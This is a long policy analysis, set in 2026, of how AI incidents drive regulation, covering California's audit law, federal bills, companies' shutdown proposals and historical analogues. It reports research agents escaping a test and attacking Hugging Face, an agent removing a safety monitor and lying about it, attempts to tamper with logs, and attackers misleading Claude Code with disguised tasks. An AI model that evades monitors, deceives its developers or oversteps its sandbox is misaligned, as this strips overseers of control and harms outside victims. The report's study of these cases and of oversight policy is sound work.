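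The votes are harder to interpret. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that the Senate passed the bill by 31 votes to 7 in January. On 30 August the Senate accepted the final version with no votes against (LegiScan gives the number in favour as both 37 and 39). The Assembly had passed that version earlier that day by 67 to 6. Some senators may have dropped their opposition because of the breach, but the August bill also required much less of companies than the January one. In the Assembly's committees, votes against the bill rose from two on 1 July to three on 13 August.

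OpenAI changed its position most visibly, but too late to affect those votes. On 9 September it endorsed SB 813, AB 1405 and two other Californian bills, which Nair (2026) identifies as SB 1119, on children's use of chatbots, and AB 1864, on biological threats. The legislature had passed SB 813 ten days earlier. Newsom received it on the afternoon of 8 September and signed it the next day, so OpenAI's endorsement at most made his decision a little easier.

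NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that OpenAI had lobbied against some of the four bills. On the same day, the company said voluntary commitments were no longer adequate and urged Congress to pass binding national rules by December. A year earlier, it had wanted fewer obligations to individual states. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), a letter to Newsom from OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked California to recognise federal and international frameworks instead.

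The breach probably sped up this change, since OpenAI could hardly argue in September that voluntary safeguards had worked. But the company had already accepted mandatory audits in Illinois, which are more burdensome than anything in SB 813. Its support for strong state rules therefore began before the breach, at least for rules it thought other states might copy or expected to pass anyway.

### How the auditing scheme works

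SB 813 defines a covered audit as a check of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. From 2029, anyone who offers such audits must register with the Government Operations Agency, pay a fee and display a registration number in advertisements. The auditor must give the company a signed report. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general.

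An auditor that wants to assess an AI system's risks as well as its legal compliance can apply to become an independent verification organisation. It must show the agency its qualifications and the tests and methods it plans to use. A company can pay for its own assessment at market rates, but cannot make the payment depend on the result. The organisation must keep its conclusions free of the company's control and report each year on its methods, funding and governance.

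SB 813 explicitly does not require an audit as a condition of developing or using an AI system in California. A developer might still want one to reassure customers or prepare for a lawsuit, because a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm may take the audit into account. The court does not have to treat it as proof that the developer was careful.

One risk is that few auditors will qualify if nobody is required to hire them. According to the 2025 committee analysis carried by CalMatters, several AI auditing firms exist largely because New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of automated hiring tools. California, by contrast, is trying to build the profession before deciding whether to require audits, which may produce better auditors but gives them fewer customers.

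SB 813 would probably not have prevented the breach even if it had been in force in July. OpenAI could have declined an assessment. The law also describes verification of a system "in operation", but the attack came mainly from a research model during an internal test. SB 315 is more relevant because it requires frameworks to address risks from internal use and an auditor to examine a company's controls. An auditor who asked how OpenAI isolated its test agents might have noticed the shared package service. But the agents went from misusing that service to attacking Hugging Face in less than two months, so an annual audit would have helped only if it came at the right time.

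### Newsom's order and two ways to stop a model

Newsom called for "sustained action from every level of government" when he signed the two bills, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). Nine days later he issued Executive Order N-9-26, which told state agencies to recommend further safeguards for the most powerful AI systems by 16 November. The order imposed no new duties on companies.

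Anthropic and OpenAI sent him proposals in October. *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, compares them. Anthropic wants the state's attorney general to be able to ask a court to suspend a model temporarily if an independent review confirms a risk of catastrophic harm. The suspension could cover the model's release, internal use or further development.

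OpenAI would instead require developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arises. It avoids the term "kill switch" because no single button could stop every AI system. Depending on the danger, someone might have to stop a training run, isolate one agent, cut off its tools or network access, or suspend a whole service. OpenAI would divide these duties among developers, computing providers and businesses that use the models, according to what each controls. It also warns that a developer can't always shut down copies of an open-weight model running on other people's computers.

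Anthropic also proposed technical "circuit breakers" that can isolate a problem in one agent, one customer's account or an entire model, so the companies agree on much of the engineering. They differ mainly over who should have the power to use them. Under OpenAI's plan, operators would initially decide whether a threat had arisen, but ignoring one would be illegal. Anthropic would also let a public official seek a suspension against the company's wishes.

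The Hugging Face breach suggests that both powers would be useful. The agents gained broad control within hours, which is too fast for a court but slow enough for a well-run company to intervene. But OpenAI's staff had seen an alert on 27 June, two weeks earlier, and decided to let the test continue. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in the iXBT article, says independent overseers should examine a developer's failure to act as well as its actions. A court could have considered the June alert only if someone had told the attorney general about it. Both companies support wider reporting of incidents, including when a model gets around its restrictions or exceeds its authority.

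Anthropic and OpenAI also both support independent assessment, but they would organise it differently. Anthropic wants developers to publish risk reports at least every six months and outside evaluators, paid from a state-managed fund, to check them. OpenAI wants a yearly audit of legal compliance, and separate technical reviews whenever serious risks arise during training, testing or internal use.

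### Congress moves from a ceiling to a floor

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a draft federal law on 4 June, five weeks before the breach. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that the draft would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. In return, developers with revenue of more than $500 million would have had to publish safety frameworks covering risks from internal use and from models getting around oversight. They would also have had to hire a federally licensed auditor twice a year. Penalties could have reached $1 million a day.

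Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He objected that the draft would make federal standards a ceiling on state rules instead of a floor. If federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, for example, a ceiling would void a state's 24-hour deadline, while a floor would override only deadlines longer than 72 hours. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, also wrote to oppose the draft.

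Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would cover developers training models with more than 10^26 calculations. It would require audits and incident reports, and let the secretary of commerce issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports 11 co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would still bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but it would not affect state rules that protect children.

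In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating an AI bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would create a duty of care requiring companies to design advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

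These proposals, together with those sent to Newsom, would place the power to stop a model in quite different hands.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, to California | Whoever operates the affected part, as a legal duty | A training run, an agent, its access to tools or a whole service |
| Anthropic's, to California | A court, at the attorney general's request | Release, internal use or further development |
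| FRONTIER Act | The secretary of commerce | The same three |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | The federal government, subject to a challenge in court | Release |
| Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act | The secretary of homeland security, after certain catastrophic incidents | The AI system as a whole |

A power that covers only model releases would not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, because the model behind most of it was still a research model. The power in the FRONTIER Act covers internal use, but only when a catastrophe is imminent. The June draft defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage, and nothing known about the breach suggests harm on that scale. Officials using a similar definition might reasonably have decided that they had no grounds to act.

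Congress did not pass any of these bills before the election. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, said that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably for the rest of the year (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). He thought only his own bill, which would require a kill switch controlled by the company, had a chance in the near term. Kingdon's policy window had partly opened, because the breach had made the problem prominent and proposals were ready. But the House and Senate still disagreed about the solution, and the White House was hostile to most of the options.

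The FRONTIER Act changed direction on 19 November, when Trahan released a summary of a new version that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan might go ahead without him. The full text was still unpublished at the end of November.

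The breach may have contributed to this change but can't fully explain it, because the bill Obernolte and Trahan introduced after the breach still included the ceiling. Opponents of preemption had been pressing Trahan since at least June, when Carson's group paid for advertisements in her home state. She made the change 16 days after an election that gave her party control of both chambers and so reduced her need for Republican votes.

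### What voters were voting about

The midterm elections on 3 November gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the new Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. That is a high figure for a subject that barely featured in earlier elections, but the poll combined two issues. Someone worried about escaped AI agents and someone angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills would have given the same answer.

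Voters clearly cared about data centres in their own right, since they passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict them. The poll figure also doesn't show which party the voters it counted supported, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. The breach may have helped candidates who wanted stricter AI rules, but the results can't show by how much.

The new Congress at least has organised support for such rules. In November, members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. It plans to draft bills and, after an AI incident, to find out what happened through its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence services. That could help Congress respond faster, but a caucus of politicians can't conduct an independent technical investigation as the NTSB does. Any law will also need Trump's signature,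 or enough votes to override his veto.

### The White House accord and the Standards Authority

Trump preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). He promised to appoint someone to oversee it. Gizmodo reported that on 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

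The accord has more members than the industry's other project but commits them to little they were not already doing or promising. Anthropic and OpenAI had supported compulsory audits in Illinois, and both had committed to embedded evaluators before the signing. Meta's signature may mean more, since Mark Zuckerberg had implied two weeks earlier that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, but the accord did not include one.

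Meanwhile, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a permanent body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed in July that an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, should test the most powerful models before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on it.

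Google, OpenAI and Anthropic modeled their planned standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the new body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had not explained how it would enforce its standards.

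Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The AI companies had originally wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order to provide it did not win enough support within the administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in late September that they were going ahead without the government and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. Without compulsory membership, a developer that disliked the standards could stay out.

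The plan also adds another body to decide which auditors are competent. California's agency will do this under SB 813, and the June draft in Congress would have given this job to a federal centre. An auditor certified by the companies it inspects would have a reason to avoid upsetting them. If California or Congress later accepted the industry's certificate in place of its own, companies that helped to write the standards could end up choosing their own examiners.

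On 4 September the lawmakers behind the Californian, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws cited the breach in calling on companies to agree an independently verified pact on the pace of development, according to Capitol Releases' *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026). Their laws require companies to disclose risks but can't slow the whole industry down, so they had a reason to want a pact as well.

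### Did the incumbents write rules for themselves?

Critics close to the White House say Anthropic and OpenAI want rules that raise costs for smaller rivals. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but objects to a few companies choosing them. Gomez has an interest of his own because Cohere competes with these companies, though this doesn't invalidate his objection.

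Some of the evidence supports him, since each company's proposals to California resemble what it was already doing. On 15 October, Anthropic recommended independent evaluators with access to its best models and internal information, and announced that METR staff had moved into its offices. OpenAI recommended compulsory shutdown mechanisms while building its own. A company can easily comply with a rule based on its existing practice, while its competitors may have to change a lot.

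The proposals also have an innocent explanation. Companies are most likely to recommend measures they have tried, and a company that has paid for a safeguard does not want careless competitors to save money by skipping it. Some of the proposals would be unwelcome to any developer. Anthropic gains no obvious commercial advantage from letting California's attorney general go to court to suspend its models, or from a state fund that would prevent it from paying its evaluators directly.

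According to NDTV, OpenAI's main reply is that national rules should cover only the few developers at the frontier and exempt open models. SB 315 largely does this with a $500 million revenue threshold. The FRONTIER Act's threshold depends on computing power, so it could also cover a young company that raised enough money to train a very large model. An incumbent might want to slow down such a competitor, but the newcomer's model could be just as dangerous as the incumbent's.

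The industry is also divided. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed at least the July version of SB 813, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) has campaigned against state AI laws generally. If the new rules simply protected large technology companies, their trade groups would probably welcome them. CCIA's economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, of which about $561 billion is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. Because it covers state AI laws of every kind, it is of very little use for working out what a safety audit would cost a frontier developer.

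More direct evidence suggests that the cost is modest for a large company. California's Government Operations Agency estimated in August 2025 that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, according to an article on the website of Senator Jerry McNerney's office. That is 0.08 per cent of $500 million, the revenue at which SB 315 begins to apply. The figure excludes the investigators' time and covers only one incident, but an audit ten times as expensive would still cost less than 1 per cent of such a company's revenue.

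OpenAI gave METR that access free, and the model METR used came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. Without free access, an investigator who lacked rich backers might have been unable to do the work. SB 813 forbids a verification organisation to accept payment that depends on its findings, but a company that gives free access one year can decline to give it the next without breaking any agreement about payment. Anthropic's proposed pooled fund would address this problem better than anything California has enacted, provided it also paid for computing.

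## Which incidents change rules and which do not

People remember the AI incidents that led to new rules and tend to forget the rest, so the well-known cases are a biased sample. Suppose 100 incidents received wide coverage and ten of them led to a rule. If eight of those ten and 72 of the other 90 had an identifiable victim, the share would be 80 per cent in both groups, so it would not explain why only some incidents led to rules. Someone who studied only the ten might wrongly conclude that victims bring about rules. To learn what makes an incident change rules, researchers also have to study incidents that changed nothing, and these are much harder to find.

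### Two incidents that made headlines but no law

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft began offering a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. Within days, users found that in long conversations it could insult them, accuse them of lying and make threats. The chatbot told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. The newspaper published the conversation on 16 February. The next day Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions, explaining that long exchanges could confuse the model. Microsoft began relaxing the limit within a week and allowed 30 questions by June.

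The Bing story was reported worldwide, but it does not appear to have produced a law. Nobody had suffered a serious injury, and Microsoft could easily suppress the behaviour within a day, long before legislators could have drafted anything. Bing and ChatGPT shared an underlying weakness, in that the safeguards of both could weaken in long conversations. A duty to test chatbots in such conversations would have been relevant to both, but few people were proposing one in 2023.

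Anthropic reported a more serious incident on 13 November 2025. It said that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about thirty organisations in several countries, and had broken into a few of them. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, describe the targets as critical national infrastructure. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making only a handful of decisions in each attack. The attackers had told Claude that it was helping a security company with defensive tests, and had split the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing login credentials that did not work.

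Anthropic banned the accounts, told the victims and the authorities, and improved its detection of such attacks. A House committee asked Amodei to testify. But some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for anyone to check its account. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people to get open models regulated out of existence. Four weeks after the announcement, President Trump signed his order discouraging state AI laws.

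No law seems to have followed directly from this incident either. Espionage was already illegal, and the culprits were beyond the reach of American courts. Bing's replies, which anyone could read, had done little harm. The spying was more harmful, but the public knew about it mainly from a company that wanted regulation and also wanted to appear vigilant.

### The AI Incident Database

Two cases can't show how often incidents change anything. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) used a much larger collection, the AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor founded and modelled on aviation's accident records. Members of the public submit news reports about harms or near misses involving AI, and editors review them. By 10 March 2025 the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Richards and her colleagues classified each incident by who was harmed and whether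 the system's developer and deployer were known. They then read all 638 reports on the 48 incidents for which editors had tagged at least one report as a response.

The editors wanted to collect official responses, in which a developer or deployer publicly acknowledges an incident without being asked. They tagged 163 reports as official responses, but Richards and colleagues found that only five met the definition. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016. Another came from the maker of a security robot that had hit a toddler in a shopping centre. The companies promised to learn from their mistakes but did not explain what they had learned.

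About 5 per cent of the incidents had a tagged response, and at most 0.5 per cent had an official one. These figures probably understate how often companies respond, because editors began tagging responses only in 2023 and companies did not submit their own. Even among incidents added since tagging began, only 5.8 per cent have a tagged response.

Most of the other tagged reports contained indirect statements, such as a spokesperson's answer to a journalist, or described the reactions of victims, campaigners and legislators. The study gives no overall rate for legislators, but it shows that demand for new laws was strongest after incidents with no known developer or deployer. These made up 9.4 per cent of the database but 29 per cent of the incidents with responses. Roughly 14 of these 90 incidents (16 per cent) had responses, compared with about 16 of the 433 (4 per cent) in which the same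 organisation had developed and deployed the system.

Four-fifths of the incidents with no known developer or deployer involved deepfakes. Richards and colleagues suggest that victims turned to legislators because they had nobody to hold responsible. In October 2023, for example, a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that someone had circulated fake nude images of its students. A 14-year-old who said she was one of more than 30 victims campaigned with her mother in Washington, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against such images. The bill was older than the incident, as Kingdon would expect. New Jersey made creating or sharing such images a crime in April 2025.

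Serious harm alone did not have this effect. Wrongful arrests involving police use of AI drew hardly any responses, although the people responsible were easy to identify. The one exception was in Detroit, where police changed how they used face recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that companies respond more fully to organisations than to individuals. Microsoft wrote a blog post after its chatbot Tay abused the public, but when one of its AI systems harmed an organisation, it opened an inquiry within a month.

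The database depends on press coverage, almost all of it in English, and a few editors submit many of the reports. One contributor reported ending searches for articles about an incident when time ran out or the articles contained nothing new. A law passed two years after an incident may therefore never be added to the incident's entry. The database also omits incidents that journalists ignored, which are the ones most likely to have changed nothing. It is better for comparing similar publicised incidents than for estimating how often incidents lead to rules.

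### Nuclear accidents and the ozone hole

Older industries have fewer cases but much better records. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 melted part of a reactor's core but released little radiation. That December, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and lets them compare their performance. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argues that operators accepted this scrutiny because another accident at any plant could have ruined them all. They also had little reason to hide good practices from one another, because most sold electricity in separate territories. The AI companies planning a Standards Authority may also fear that one company's disaster would harm them all, but they compete directly for customers and staff.

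Three Mile Island led to no treaty, but Chernobyl led to two within five months. After the reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing until Swedish workers detected the fallout two days later. In September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted one convention that requires countries to give early notice of a nuclear accident and another on emergency assistance. The drafters could build on voluntary guidelines that the agency had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. Both conventions addressed the Soviet silence and the response to an accident, not the design or operation of the reactor. Countries did not adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear plants until 1994.

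The Fukushima accident of March 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but the IAEA's members responded with a non-binding action plan. Switzerland proposed stronger safety obligations in 2013, but two years later countries settled for a declaration. Fukushima did change rules within some countries. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, and Germany decided to close all its plants.

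The ozone hole was a discovery rather than an accident. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers resisted regulation for a decade. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in May 1985, two months after countries had signed a general convention on protecting the ozone layer. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, accepted the need for international limits, and countries agreed on them the following year in the Montreal Protocol. Countries have since phased out about 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, compared with 1990 levels.

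People who hope that an AI "warning shot" will lead to international agreement have used cases like these to list conditions for that to happen. The table applies five of them.

| Event | International result | Existing institution | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Ready solution | Favourable politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No treaty | Yes | Yes | No | Mainly for American regulators and operators | Little foreign pressure |
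| Ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol in 28 months | Yes | Not settled when countries signed | Yes | Partly | Yes, by 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two treaties in five months | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Non-binding plan in six months | Yes | Yes | Very little | Partly | No |

All four cases had an existing institution, so they can't show whether one is necessary. A clear cause seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still collecting the decisive evidence that CFCs had caused the ozone hole. At Fukushima, nobody doubted where the radiation came from. Whether the harm crossed borders fits the results best, but Covid-19 spread worldwide and countries still took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, which left the rules on sharing pathogens for later.

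Favourable politics also fits, but almost by definition, since we often judge the politics favourable because countries reached an agreement. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and these cases cover only four of them. There are also other possible explanations, such as the treaties on notification, assistance and plant safety that countries already had by 2011, which meant Fukushima left fewer obvious gaps to fill. The conditions work best as a checklist of what might obstruct an agreement. By that standard, the espionage campaign was unlikely to produce one. It harmed organisations in several countries, but AI had no equivalent of the IAEA, outsiders could not confirm the details, and any useful agreement would have had to include the government accused of the attack.

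### How reporting rules decide what becomes known

Sweden could detect Chernobyl's fallout with its own instruments, but a foreign government has no comparable way to detect an AI agent escaping its sandbox. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises the nonprofit's December 2025 discussion with 36 experts, reports that AI incidents come to light mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits. A reporting rule can reveal incidents that these channels miss, but which ones depends on who must report, what they must report and what happens to them after they do.

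Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine American fields, including aviation, dams, medicines and pesticides. They found that one system rarely serves both learning and accountability well, because people who expect a fine have a reason to keep quiet. Aviation separates the two by letting pilots send confidential reports of mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them. Pilots who report an unintentional violation avoid a penalty in most cases, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can still punish violations it learns about by other means.

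Collecting reports from several kinds of people also helps. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems capture 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports come through one system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7 per cent of all reports and add details to another 7 per cent.

The Hugging Face breach shows why it matters who can report an AI incident, because the victim noticed the attack days before the developer did. A reporting system open only to developers would have received no report of the breach until 20 July. If victims could also report, the system's operators could have learned of the breach at least four days earlier and asked the main developers to search their logs.

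A July 2025 survey by Wei and Heim found that only China and the European Union had adopted compulsory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. California has since added a reporting requirement through SB 53, but legislators still disagree about what should count as an incident. The Future Society distinguishes definitions that require proven damage from those that include hazards and near misses. Requiring proven damage excludes early warnings, but including near misses can leave officials with too many trivial reports. One proposal from its discussion was to make reporting compulsory for severe incidents and voluntary for near misses. That would keep the number of reports manageable, but companies could choose whether to disclose events like OpenAI's escapes in May and June 2026.

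### Laws that wait for confirmed harm

Gomez and colleagues addressed this problem of definition by writing eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, borrowing from public health, finance and other fields. They then worked through ten real incidents, asking what officials would have done given the evidence available at different times.

| Result | Incidents |
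|---|---|
| Escalate: international coordination needed | The espionage campaign with Claude, Grok's sexualised images, psychological harm to chatbot users, a Russian influence campaign, and Russian efforts to plant propaganda in AI training data |
| Alert: information sharing or support needed | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
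| Discard: no international response needed | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed use of AI, military targeting systems, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which the role of AI was clear. The espionage campaign triggered immediate escalation, although it led to no law. The criteria excluded the school shooting because AI had not caused the attack, even though the public could reasonably want a rule about when a company must call the police.

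Gomez and colleagues found that the EU's AI Act and SB 53 mostly require incident reports only once harm is confirmed. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. A thief might not use the weights for months, and the developer might never find out what happened. By contrast, the World Health Organization's rules require countries to report a single case of smallpox, because waiting for an outbreak would use up the time they have to prevent one.

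They found only one clause in either law that clearly does not require harm, which is SB 53's clause on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. The GPT-6 Astra agent that removed a safety monitor and lied about it seems to fit that description. Nobody was injured in the Hugging Face breach, so on this reading the law might not have required OpenAI to report it unless the agents' attempts to tamper with logs counted as deception.

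Both laws also treat incidents one at a time. Gomez and colleagues cite an AI Forensics figure that Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak. A single image might rate as moderately severe, but all of them together were plainly worse. European financial rules avoid this problem by making firms combine computer failures that have the same cause.

Some harms are continuing conditions with no clear beginning, such as the possible signs of psychosis or mania that OpenAI estimated 0.07 per cent of its weekly users showed. Gomez and colleagues propose that companies measure such conditions regularly and report abnormal changes, as banks do with fraud losses. If the share rose from 0.07 to 0.10 per cent of 800 million users, 240,000 more people would show these signs each week, but no single conversation would have triggered a report. Companies would first have to agree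 on what to count, because OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure different things.

This was a modest test, because Gomez and colleagues wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results themselves. They acknowledge that other assessors might judge differently. Their severity scale also gave uncertain results. They say that the Grok images and the psychological harm passed the threshold for severe harm once they grouped the individual cases, but that neither reached the required level in any one category. Their own judgement therefore seems to have mattered more than the written scale. Their criticism of the two laws does not depend on the scale, because anyone can check whether a definition requires harm.

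### Repeated incidents without a disaster

Incidents that fall below a reporting threshold can still change an organisation, because its staff get used to them. Barkett and colleagues argue that this is happening in AI development. A developer tests a model, releases it, and takes the lack of a catastrophe as evidence that both the model and the tests were adequate. The next model is more capable, but anyone who asks for stricter tests has to explain why the old ones, which seemed to work, are no longer enough.

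AI companies are arguably in some ways worse placed than NASA or Boeing. NASA had mature procedures and Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737, while none of the leading AI companies is much more than a decade old. An engineer can inspect an eroded O-ring, but it is much harder to tell whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or just normal variation. AI companies also write many of the tests they have to pass.

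OpenAI's decision to let its test continue after the alert of 27 June 2026 fits the argument. Some staff had known about the agents' message board since May, and nothing terrible had happened since. But when a model reached the internet in September, OpenAI stopped training the same day. A well-publicised breach with an outside victim may have interrupted the drift that smaller, private incidents had allowed.

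Barkett and colleagues caution that "consistency is not proof" and that the full record of such drift usually becomes available only after a disaster. Safety researchers' resignations and rewritten safety policies could be signs of drift, but they could equally be signs of organisations learning under difficult conditions. AI developers discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing did before their disasters, though Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough if the incentives stay the same.

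The timing and direction of changes to companies' safety policies can partly show whether the companies are learning or drifting. If they are learning, the changes should follow new evidence about safety, whereas drift should produce more permissive policies in response to competitive pressure. Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause gives evidence for both. The company cited ambiguous test results, as we would expect from learning, but also the danger of stopping while careless rivals continued, which fits drift. Researchers could code every published revision from several companies and compare the dates with those of safety findings and rivals' releases.

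### Do incidents and warnings change public opinion?

Legislators might respond to an incident because it has changed what voters think. The best repeated measure of voters' views comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks Americans whether they are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, 38 per cent of 11,004 adults were more concerned. By August 2023 the figure was 52 per cent of 11,201. Bing's hostile replies to users, the release of GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a pause all came between these polls. Opinion clearly changed, but the polls can't separate the effect of an incident from that of the technology's sudden arrival.

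The figure then hardly moved. In June 2025, after two more years of deepfakes, lawsuits and warnings, it was 50 per cent of 5,023 adults. This suggests publicised incidents do not steadily add to public concern, although they may keep it from falling.

Experiments can isolate the effect of a warning better than polls. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments with 10,800 participants in total in the United States and Britain. People who read about catastrophic risks from AI became more concerned about catastrophe without becoming less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The result weakens the objection that talk of extinction distracts the public from present problems. But people who read a few headlines in a survey may forget them within days, and concern may not lead them to act.

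In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British research group, published a randomised trial that tested how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants went on to sign a real petition for AI regulation. Extinction may have scored low because even people who think it important do not see what they could do about it, whereas a resident can object to a local data centre. This may help explain why American voters passed so many measures against data centres in 2026 while Congress was still arguing over rogue agents.

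Polls taken after the Hugging Face breach show that Americans were worried about AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 American adults on 16–18 September. Most feared that AI models would harm people by acting on their own, and even more feared that people would use models to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI altogether, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. In October, 64 per cent of respondents to an AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

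Neither result shows that the breach caused the worry, because each was measured only once, after the breach. Support for regulation was already high well before July. In a Gallup poll published in 2025, 80 per cent of Americans supported rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. To measure the effect of the next incident, pollsters would need to ask the same question before and after it. If each poll had a margin of error of 2.5 points, as CBS News' did, the result would have to change by about 3.5 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.
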